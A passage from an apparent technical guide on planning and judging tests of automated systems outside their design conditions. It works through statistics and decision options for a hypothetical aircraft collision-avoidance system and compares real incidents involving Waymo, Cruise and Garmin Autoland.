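Formal verification is the only method in the table that does not depend on sampling. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) applies it to VerticalCAS, a network that gives pilots vertical advice. To represent a delay of up to three seconds, the method lets the pilot follow any advice from the previous three seconds and collects every situation that could result. These included near-collisions, as in the earlier calculation for late pilots. A proof of safety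 would have covered every pattern of delay in the model, but not delays longer than three seconds.

### Planning the tests

Hawkins and colleagues give little detail in Activity 26, the test of the minimum risk strategy, beyond asking for a separate report of the results. The method comes from their revised verification stage, which has three practical steps:

1. **Strategy.** Choose testing, formal verification or both, and explain how the activities together give enough evidence. The guidance advises caution with formal methods and wants developers to combine them with testing.
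2. **Plan.** Describe each test case with its required result, and justify both the choice of cases and the test environment.
3. **Tests and log.** Record what the team actually did, when and by whom, along with any problems, fixes and decisions made on the way.

Writing down the required result before a run prevents a common kind of self-deception. In the PYCASX encounter, the crew should pass at least 500 feet below the light aircraft. If a slow remote pilot passes 410 feet below it, the run has failed. Without a written target, a team might see that nobody collided and call the same run a success.

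The plan must also justify its test coverage. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the test cases address every safety requirement, enough values and combinations of the domain's features, enough operating scenarios, and enough edge cases, meaning rare events with serious consequences. No complete list of features exists outside the domain, so a reasonable substitute is to claim coverage only for the conditions selected earlier. For PYCASX, these are six scenarios with stated ranges.

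A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which variables it covers. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies a coverage-driven method to HCAS and VCAS, and deliberately restricts the design domain to the networks' immediate inputs. HCAS has seven, including the distance to the intruder, the two speeds and the previous advice. Pilot reaction time is not among them, so even complete coverage would not include a slow pilot. In the paper's domain for VCAS, altitude differences extend to 2,800 feet, whereas in Werner and colleagues' domain they extend to 10,000 feet. Both choices are legitimate for a study of the networks, but an assessor who saw only the percentage could mistake it for coverage of the whole system.

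York's guidance covers safety work only up to deployment, so a team that plans supervised operation needs a procedure for that stage from another source.

### Four measures

The team should define its measures before the first run, including what it divides by:

- **Exits recognised:** the number of departures from the design conditions that the system or crew detected by the deadline, divided by all departures.
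- **Time outside:** the time from the start of the condition until the system is back inside its design conditions or in a stable state. The part before recognition deserves its own figure.
- **Fallbacks completed:** the number of fallbacks that reached a stable state, divided by the number that started.
- **Harm during the fallback:** the number of fallbacks that endangered someone, divided by the number that started.

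Suppose a team runs the encounter 200 times. In 170 runs, the crew learn of the light aircraft in time and begin to avoid it. They reach a safe distance in 153 of those 170 runs, and in two of the 170 the descent brings them close to a third aircraft. The recognition rate is 85 percent (170 ÷ 200), the completion rate 90 percent (153 ÷ 170) and the rate of harm 1.2 percent (2 ÷ 170). A summary with only the completion rate would leave out the 30 runs in which no fallback started. Across all 200 runs, the fallback protected the crew in 153, or 76.5 percent.

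Hawkins and colleagues expect autonomous operation outside the operating domain to be limited, or even transient. The average time spent outside is a poor way to report this because it can hide a long exit. If 99 exits last ten seconds each and one lasts ten minutes, the average is about 16 seconds. The report should therefore also give the longest time.

The team also needs a threshold for harm. Aviation researchers commonly count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A pass with 110 feet of vertical separation would not count, so the team should also record the smallest separation in each run.

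### How many runs are enough

If a fallback fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
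| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

300 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1 percent. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and a team that expects one failure needs 473 runs to keep the limit below 1 percent. If the team repairs the system after the failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different design.

Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how often the fallback is needed. If a fleet has 2,000 encounters a year with aircraft that do not broadcast, a failure rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 20 failures a year.

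The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten crews who fly 30 encounters each produce 300 runs, but a crew who have met one invisible aircraft will look out for the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective number of runs:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per crew and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same crew. With m = 30 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 44 independent runs, and the failure rate could be as high as 6.6 percent. If each crew performed the same way in every run, the 300 runs would count as only ten, and the upper limit would be 26 percent.

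Finally, the result holds only for the conditions in the sample, so 300 clean runs in clear air support no claim about cloud. If the team divides 300 clean runs equally among the six PYCASX scenarios, each scenario has 50 runs and its own limit of 5.8 percent. The 1 percent limit applies only to the six scenarios combined, and only if real flights meet the six conditions in equal proportions, which is very unlikely.

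### When the simulator is outside its own domain

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its results with measurements from real operation, and most of these measurements come from inside the design conditions. The simulator extrapolates outside those conditions, much as a neural network does.

Suppose a team tests PYCASX in icing with a flight model validated only for clean wings. The simulated airliner climbs at its usual 2,000 feet per minute and avoids the intruder. A real airliner with ice on its wings might climb at only 800. PYCASX passes the test because the simulator leaves out the loss of climb performance that makes icing dangerous.

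Better weather models can narrow this gap. Torens and Gupta are building a DLR simulator on the game engine Unreal Engine 5 that can show rain, snow, fog and different daylight. They want it to generate scenarios inside the design domain and at its edges. Their November 2025 description gives no results yet. Realistic images would help test a camera, but modelling an aircraft's loss of climb in ice needs its own data.

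A team can check the critical part of the model, such as the effect of ice on climb, against wind-tunnel or flight data. It can also put real components into the simulation, which Hawkins and colleagues recommend to make the data more representative. Finally, it can vary the uncertain values. If the crew escape at an assumed climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute but not at 800, and nobody knows which rate is right, the simulation has not shown whether they would escape.

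### A campaign with slow pilots and faulty altimeters

The 2026 runway and lunar-lander experiments described above deliberately went outside the design conditions, but they tested detection and not what happens afterwards. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* simulated the whole chain from sensor to pilot to aircraft. Slow pilots and sensor errors are normal conditions for the systems it studied, TCAS II and ACAS Xa, but similar conditions would be out of design for PYCASX's networks, whose design domains assume that pilots respond instantly and GPS is perfect.

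The campaign used four sets of 50,000 encounters at about 12,000 feet. In each encounter, two aircraft with the same equipment would have come within near-collision distance if nobody had acted. The first set had only straight paths, the second added turns, the third added changes in vertical rate instead, and the fourth had both. Some simulated pilots responded after the standard delay. Others varied in how quickly and how strongly they responded, or did not respond at all.

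Pilot performance was typically the largest contributor to near-collisions, and it mattered far more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. In one encounter, a late response was worse than none. The aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded in the standard way, and 450 feet apart when one did not respond at all. When that pilot responded late, the aircraft nearly collided, because the pilot had only just begun to follow the first advice when the equipment reversed it. A test that included only standard responses and non-responses would have missed this near-collision.

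Stroeve also checked a common shortcut. Analysts often simulate each encounter once without errors and then add a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance. But an altimeter error during the encounter can change the advice itself, and with it both flight paths. Simulating the errors from the start raised the estimated probability of a near-collision:

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
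|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Turns | 5.6% higher | 63% higher |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% higher | 20% higher |
| Both | 5.8% higher | 10% higher |

The increases may be larger for ACAS Xa because its design was fitted too closely to the same shortcut. Its designers repeatedly adjusted it to perform well in simulations, which Stroeve suspects used that shortcut. An approval test that reused those simulations could not reveal the problem, so Stroeve wants the models used for approval to be sufficiently independent of those used for design, for the same reason that machine-learning engineers keep test data separate from training data.

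In another part of the work, drones followed guidance from ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which is meant to keep them well apart before any emergency. Two drones converged at 45 degrees and equal speed, and the remote pilot of one followed the guidance with a 12-second delay. The drones stayed 1.4 kilometres apart but never passed each other. The share of completed fallbacks would have revealed this failure, which a measure of harm alone would have counted as a success.

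These figures are better evidence of which factors a PYCASX campaign must vary. They do not show how often near-collisions happen in real airspace, because the encounter sets do not reflect how often each encounter really occurs and the pilots are simulated.

### Six possible decisions

A test result has no effect until someone decides what to do about it. For hazardous failures, Hawkins and colleagues name three remedies: a design change, a limit on how people may use the system, or an additional safety requirement. Findings from out-of-design scenarios allow a somewhat wider choice:

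| Decision | When it suits | PYCASX example | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the domain | Users can see the new limit and keep to it | Require a climb rate of 2,500 ft/min instead of 2,000 | Tests of recognition at the new boundary |
| Redesign | The cause is in the system and occurs often | Allow for pilot delay when calculating advice | Repetition of every test the change could affect |
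| Add or strengthen a fallback | The condition will occur whatever the rules say | Have controllers order the descent in their first call | Tests of the fallback in that condition |
| Write the limit into instructions and training | People can notice the condition and have time to act | Teach crews what a blank display means | A check that crews still know it months later |
| Accept the remaining risk | The risk is small and further reduction is impractical | Very small GPS errors | The name of whoever accepts it, and a review date |
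| Refuse deployment | A serious scenario leaves people without a fallback | PYCASX as the only protection where many aircraft lack ADS-B | A statement of what evidence would reopen the case |

Narrowing the domain improves safety only if crews then switch the aid off or avoid the condition, and if whatever they use instead works better. Teams are tempted to do it because it needs only a new row in a table, but they forget the paperwork it creates. Werner and colleagues require the operational domain and the ConOps to remain consistent, so a new limit in one means revising the other.

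Instructions also take little effort to write and are often necessary, but they depend on a person remembering them at the right moment. They should not be the only answer to a problem that the developers could remove.

Accepting a risk is a legitimate decision if somebody with the authority to make it has seen the evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, assumes that no system is free of risk. Decision-makers should weigh the known remaining risks, and the risk that they have misunderstood them, against operational needs, policy and their tolerance for risk. They should repeat the assessment periodically or after particular events.

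That framework's central claim covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope", although Kapusta and colleagues also expect an autonomous car to avoid a collision if a passenger jet lands on the highway. A signature under the central claim would not clearly cover such an event, so a team that uses the framework should add a separate claim about operation outside the scope and have someone accept that too.

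Stroeve and colleagues rate each performance area, from safety to environmental sustainability, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. The team then either changes the design at its current stage or develops it further. A tolerable rating needs care because a poor result in one area can become tolerable due to benefits in another. If the poor result is a higher chance of collision, the record should name the benefit and who receives it.

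### The pilot's reaction time, from finding to decision

Both learned parts of PYCASX assume that the pilot reacts instantly, while ICAO allows five seconds for a first advisory. To measure the effect of this difference, a team could run the same encounters with several delays. Stroeve's variable pilot model is a useful starting point. Its response time to a first advisory is a fixed 2.5 seconds of preparation plus a random delay with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The random delay follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

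The average response takes five seconds, but about 39 percent take longer, and one in 20 takes more than 7.8 seconds. At a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute, a 7.8-second delay leaves the aircraft about 260 feet lower than an immediate response would. Changing the assumed response time from 0 to exactly 5 seconds would still leave the responses longer than 5 seconds outside the design domain.

The team can now go through the six decisions:

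- **Narrow the domain?** A limit of 0 seconds would exclude every human pilot. Only an autopilot that flew the advice itself could come close, and PYCASX would then no longer be an aid that leaves the decision to the crew.
- **Redesign?** This removes the cause. The optimisation behind ACAS Xa already includes a model of how pilots respond, so the method exists.
- **Strengthen the fallback?** An earlier alert about nearby traffic, such as TCAS II gives, could prepare the crew and shorten the delay. It would not eliminate it.
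- **Instructions and training?** Practice should make slow responses rarer. But the ConOps also requires pilots to check that a manoeuvre is safe, and telling them to hurry could undermine that check.
- **Accept the risk?** The delay affects almost every advisory, so this is hard to defend.
- **Refuse deployment?** Yes, until the redesigned system has passed its tests.

The sensible decision is to combine redesign with training and keep PYCASX off operational flights in the meantime. The developers would recalculate the advice tables for longer delays, for example up to eight seconds, and retrain the networks on them. Christensen and colleagues explain that HCAS alone has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. The developers would also need to rebuild the Safety Net, because its corrections come from the old tables.

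The developers would also add a penalty on repeated reversals, which makes the software keep its previous advice when it would otherwise reverse a second time. The penalty comes from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The published calculation covers a delay of three seconds, so the developers would have to repeat it for a delay of eight seconds.

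Some conflicts resolve themselves before the aircraft get close, so a system that issues advice earlier will probably issue more that turns out to be unnecessary. The new tests should count unnecessary advice as well as near-collisions. They should also use a different pilot model from the one used to produce the new tables, ideally with delays measured in real crews.

Both domain tables then need a row giving the reaction time as "0 to 8 seconds". About one response in 20 would still be slower. These slower responses need their own scenario, and a named person has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

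### Signs of a weak scenario set

An assessor rarely has time to repeat the tests, but can look for these signs:

- Every scenario ends well. Either the team stopped each story too early or it chose only conditions that the system can handle.
- No scenario combines two departures, even where one disables the fallback for the other, as cloud does for the pilots' lookout.
- A limit has no owner. The text states that "crews should be aware" of it, but nobody has the job of telling them.
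- The required results have no date, or a date after the tests.
- The report gives one success rate for all conditions together, or leaves out the runs in which no fallback started.
- The number of runs is large and the number of crews small.
- A high coverage figure comes without a list of the variables it covers.
- The team has validated the simulator only inside the design conditions, or used the same models to tune the system and to approve it.
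- People in the scenarios are always alert, and respond either at once or never.
- The log contains no problems, and no finding has ever changed the design, the domain or the instructions.

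## What real departures from design conditions have shown

An assessor can also compare a scenario set with events that have already happened. Four recent ones are useful here. A power cut stalled Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, Garmin's automatic landing system handled its first real emergency, and Waymo cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. The same five questions apply to each:

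1. Which condition was unusual, and was it inside the stated domain?
2. Did the system or its operator recognise it?
3. What did the fallback do?
4. What limit did the event reveal?
5. Which scenario, written beforehand, would have exposed that limit?

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it matters who reported what.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. The city's transport agency answered for the emergency, fire and police departments as well, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco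 Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A third source is the text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive, which a newspaper obtained and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights are dark, and cars cross without notable problems | Waymo |
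| 2:20 | The first fire crew at the substation has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | City |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars, because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote assistants rise far above the usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | City |
| 5:46 | The mayor writes that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire | Text messages |
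| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | City |
| 8:24 | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear | Text messages |

Dark traffic lights were within the stated domain. Waymo designs its cars to treat them as four-way stops, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. If a car's software is uncertain, the car asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits. The number of cars doing this at once was unusual. Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when the service was new, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. The fallback was therefore designed for a limited number of simultaneous requests, and the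 fleet had outgrown that limit.

The cars recognised the dark lights, but detecting the surge was the company's responsibility. The surge came five hours after the first lights went dark, and the suspension followed almost an hour later. The Voice of San Francisco reports two reasons for the delay from a city hearing in March 2026. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, and Waymo did not want to cancel trips while passengers were still on their way. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

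Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, an average of just under two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreports this as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. A spokesperson told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two. The city found at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars, and believes its staff did not record many others because they had more urgent work.

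The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes behind a stationary Waymo car. These figures are compatible with Waymo's high share of stops that resolved themselves, because a car that eventually drives on can still delay an ambulance behind it.

The city also had a fallback, a Waymo telephone line for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, including 53 minutes on a single call. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on this line. By that account, the same surge impaired both the first fallback and the means of getting help when it failed.

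Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis by Stanford CIS, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. A queue that treats each car separately can't set that order, and only dividing requests by assistants, as in the earlier snowstorm calculation, will underestimate the delay. KQED reported that there were about 70 assistants for a fleet of some 3,000 cars across the country. Waymo says it can add more assistants when demand rises.

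A scenario with an ordinary cause could have exposed all this. It could begin with a power cut on a busy Saturday that puts out the lights in a third of the city. The utility promises power within two hours, but the lights stay out all evening. About 800 cars are in the area, and each may send several requests. The writer then has to state how many waiting requests make the company stop accepting rides, who decides this, and how a fire crew moves a car out of the way when nobody answers the phone. The scenario should run until the streets are clear, because ending it with the suspension at 5:55 would leave out the two hours in which the city received most of its reports.

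#### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has installed an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This is a sensible repair, but it relaxes a check that Waymo introduced for safety, so a test of the new version should count wrong crossings as well as long waits.

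Two California laws address the delays for emergency services. Since July 2026, AB 1777, passed in 2024, has required operators to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) describes the second, SB 1246, which does not take effect until July 2028. It will penalize companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency, and will require companies to have technicians who can come to the scene. During a system-wide failure, companies will also have to tell local authorities where their vehicles are.

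The city wanted more, and asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and to have companies test them in tabletop exercises with public agencies. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the proceeding needed to address. The draft of CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers exemptions, permits, airports, new vehicle types and disclosure of the operational domain, but not emergency plans. According to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), commissioners adopted it unanimously on 3 December 2026 and extended public disclosure of the domain to more programmes. Such disclosure would hardly have helped in the power cut, because the city would have read that Waymo's cars can handle dark traffic lights, which was true of each car but misleading about 829 of them together.

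The proceeding remains open, so the CPUC may still take up emergency plans. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego. Any limit on simultaneous requests will need revision as the fleet grows.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

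On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which also hit her. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Exponent, a consultancy Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi's software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car up to the first collision.

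The street and traffic seem to have been ordinary for a robotaxi. The unusual condition was a person under the vehicle after the impact. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's finding that the software detected the collision but mistook it for one from the side, and its response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi, which had already stopped, moved off again and dragged the woman 20 feet (about six metres), causing severe injuries, which she survived.

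Exponent found that the software made this decision because it failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's own position. The fallback relied on the same faulty perception of the surroundings. It also replaced a fairly safe state with a worse one, because its designers had treated the side of the road as the place to go after such a collision.

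That preference for pulling over is reasonable after a minor bump, when a car left standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. The mistake was to let the car move without establishing that nobody was underneath. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company as saying that a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary", for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground.

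A short scenario would have exposed the limit. The car has hit something and stopped, and the software can no longer locate a pedestrian who was in front of the car a second ago. Who or what confirms that she is not underneath before the car moves again? The scenario doesn't need the second car or the wrong classification, because any collision with a pedestrian can raise the same question. A tabletop team would probably have raised it if they had continued the scenario past the first stop.

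Cruise's statements to the authorities after the crash damaged the company as much as the manoeuvre did. By Cruise's own account, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to examine its conduct, found that the company's leaders and over 100 employees knew of the dragging by that morning. According to Luu's notes on the firm's report, they planned to disclose it by playing the full video. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian.

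After the incident, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise eventually ceased operations. A scenario can name the person who informs the regulator and list what that person must report, including every movement of the vehicle after the first impact, though it cannot make a company candid.

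The public evidence on this event is narrow, despite the many articles about it. Even Koopman's safety paper (2024) relies mainly on the reports that Cruise commissioned. Quinn Emanuel expressly left the assessment of Cruise's safety processes to engineers, so its report does not show whether anyone had considered a pedestrian under the car before the crash.

### Garmin's Autoland, a fallback that worked

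On the same afternoon as the San Francisco power cut, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, in a King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, with no passengers aboard. The aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, where the air is thin enough to make a crew unconscious within minutes. The Air Current explains that Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode starts a descent when cabin pressure is abnormally low, and if it stays active for long enough, a second system called Autoland takes over and lands the aircraft. A pilot or passenger can also start Autoland by pressing a button. Autoland landed the King Air safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

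AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) calls this the first activation in service. The aircraft had left its normal operating conditions, but Garmin had designed the fallback for this kind of emergency. The emergency was comparatively easy to recognize because a sensor can measure cabin pressure. None of the other three events came closer to the ideal sequence, in which a measurable condition triggers an automatic response that ends in a stable state.

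The landing supports the general case for automatic fallbacks, but it should not count as a success for machine learning. King Air Magazine quotes a description of Autoland as a certified autonomous system, but a system can be autonomous without containing a learned model. Neither Garmin nor the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, mentioned machine learning in their published comments on the landing. It is also a single case, and by the calculation used earlier for test runs, one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent.

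Autoland's automated messages reported that the crew were incapacitated, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, but both pilots were conscious. The operator says that the two systems engaged automatically, as designed, and that the crew then chose to leave Autoland in control. A long emergency descent is only indirect evidence that a crew cannot fly. It is a good reason for the system to take over, since waiting for certainty could be fatal, but a poor basis for telling others what has happened on board.

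The wrong message caused no reported harm, but it might in other circumstances, for example if a controller assumed that nobody on board could change course to avoid another aircraft. A useful scenario would therefore begin with Autoland taking over while both pilots are awake. It would state what the system announces, how the pilots correct the announcement, and what they must do to take back control. It should also cover a crew who are awake but confused by lack of oxygen, because they may not realize that they should leave the system alone.

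The operator flew the King Air to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet. At that altitude, another loss of cabin pressure would have been far less dangerous. Whatever the operator's reasons, the flight resembles operation in a reduced domain, where the aircraft keeps to a lower ceiling until somebody has dealt with the fault.

### Construction zones, gridlock and floods in 2026

Waymo's incidents in 2026 help show whether the lessons of the power cut carried over to other conditions. The most serious involved construction zones. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, according to the state's DMV. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the DMV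 banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere the same day.

The DMV cites an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. Both statements can be true, since a car can pass close to a road worker without touching anyone.

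The statements Kelety quotes leave open whether active construction zones were inside Waymo's domain. If they were, the cars failed at a task they should have handled; otherwise, the cars left their domain without recognising it in time, and no fallback kept them out of the zones. In either case, the cars continued where they should have stopped, the opposite of what happened in the power cut. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo has shown that its corrections work.

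A suitable scenario would shift the boundary of the design conditions while the car is approaching it. For example, workers have just begun to close a lane and half the cones are in place, but the car's map shows an open road. The scenario description should state which indication of the closure the car can detect first, at what distance, and where the car can stop without endangering the workers or the traffic behind it.

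Traffic caused a different failure after the Fourth of July fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck near the Presidio in San Francisco, and tow trucks had to remove some that ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car can wait in a jam only as long as its battery lasts, so waiting is not a stable state, even if it looks like one. An alert for dark traffic lights would presumably not have detected this problem. The repair after December had dealt with the cause of one surge, but many cars could still get stuck at once for another reason.

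Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* still lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that the flood disabled. Two reported cars are a much smaller problem than 42 reported incidents, but the comparison is rough because a forecast storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

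The four main events compare as follows:

| Event | Inside the domain? | Recognised? | Fallback | Limit revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, power cut | Each dark light, yes; the number of requests, no | By the cars, yes; by the company, late | Cars waited for remote assistants | Too many requests at once, with the emergency line overloaded as well |
| Cruise, pedestrian | The street apparently yes; a person under the car, no | Collision yes, its type no | The car pulled over and dragged her | The fallback relied on the picture that had failed |
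| Garmin Autoland | Outside normal flight, inside the fallback's conditions | Yes | Safe automatic landing | A proxy mistook a conscious crew for an incapacitated one |
| Waymo, construction zones | Unclear | No, or too late | None that kept the cars out | The cars carried on where they should have stopped |

The Cruise and Waymo cases also show why a developer cannot rely on one safe default for all conditions. In 2023 a Cruise taxi injured a woman when it moved, and in 2025 Waymo taxis delayed an ambulance and fire crews by staying still during a power cut. Cruise's recall made staying still the right response in one situation, but if another company had copied that response for every situation, it would have worsened the disruption during the power cut.

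### Could anyone have written these scenarios beforehand?

After an accident, the missing scenario looks obvious, even though it was one of hundreds of candidates and the team may have been able to describe only six. A fairer test is whether the information available before the accident gave the team a reason to choose that scenario over others. Showing that somebody could have imagined the condition is not enough, because people can easily imagine many conditions, such as a power cut, without having a reason to prioritize them.

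The strongest objection to blaming Waymo is that its method had worked: its cars had handled dark traffic lights in smaller outages, and they crossed thousands more that day. A team that ranked conditions by the harm a single car could do might well have put a stopped car near the bottom, because stopping was supposed to be the safe response.

Success in a small outage is weak evidence that a system will cope with a large one. Delays stay short until requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and then they grow quickly. Waymo could have calculated roughly when this would happen, because it knew how many cars it had, how often they sent requests at dark traffic lights and how many assistants were on duty. The city did not have these figures, so it could not make the same calculation. SFMTA still cannot see detailed data on where Waymo's cars stopped and for how long, because the company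 claims confidentiality.

There had also been warnings about the consequences. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, August 2023) reported that unexpected stops of Cruise's cars had lasted from minutes to hours. On 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times, spent 38 minutes on the calls and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Waymo called the circumstances of 20 December a novel challenge, which is a fair description of their scale. However, the telephone line had failed before, and a scenario about such a failure was clearly foreseeable.

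The Cruise case is harder to judge. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict that another car would throw a pedestrian in front of the taxi and that the software would then mistake the impact for one from the side. But people do end up under cars after collisions in ordinary traffic. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first impact, but that does not excuse the taxi for moving again afterwards. The designers had to decide in advance what the car would do after any impact, and they could have considered then whether it would be safe to move.

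If a long emergency descent can start Autoland, it can do so while the pilots are awake. A reviewer could have found this mismatch without any accident data by comparing the trigger with the text of the message. The problems in construction zones were the most clearly foreseeable. The DMV reports similar incidents on 18 May 2026, almost six months before those of November, and Waymo had already suspended its freeway service once that year over safety concerns, as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports. UN Regulation No. 157 had also named roadworks as an unexpected event years earlier.

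After an incident, a team can also prepare too narrowly for a repeat of it. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights and the mobile network at the same time. The cars would then need remote assistants more than usual but be unable to reach them, so extra staff would not help. San Francisco has planned for a major earthquake for years, so an operator could not call the scenario unforeseeable if one stranded its driverless cars on an evacuation route.
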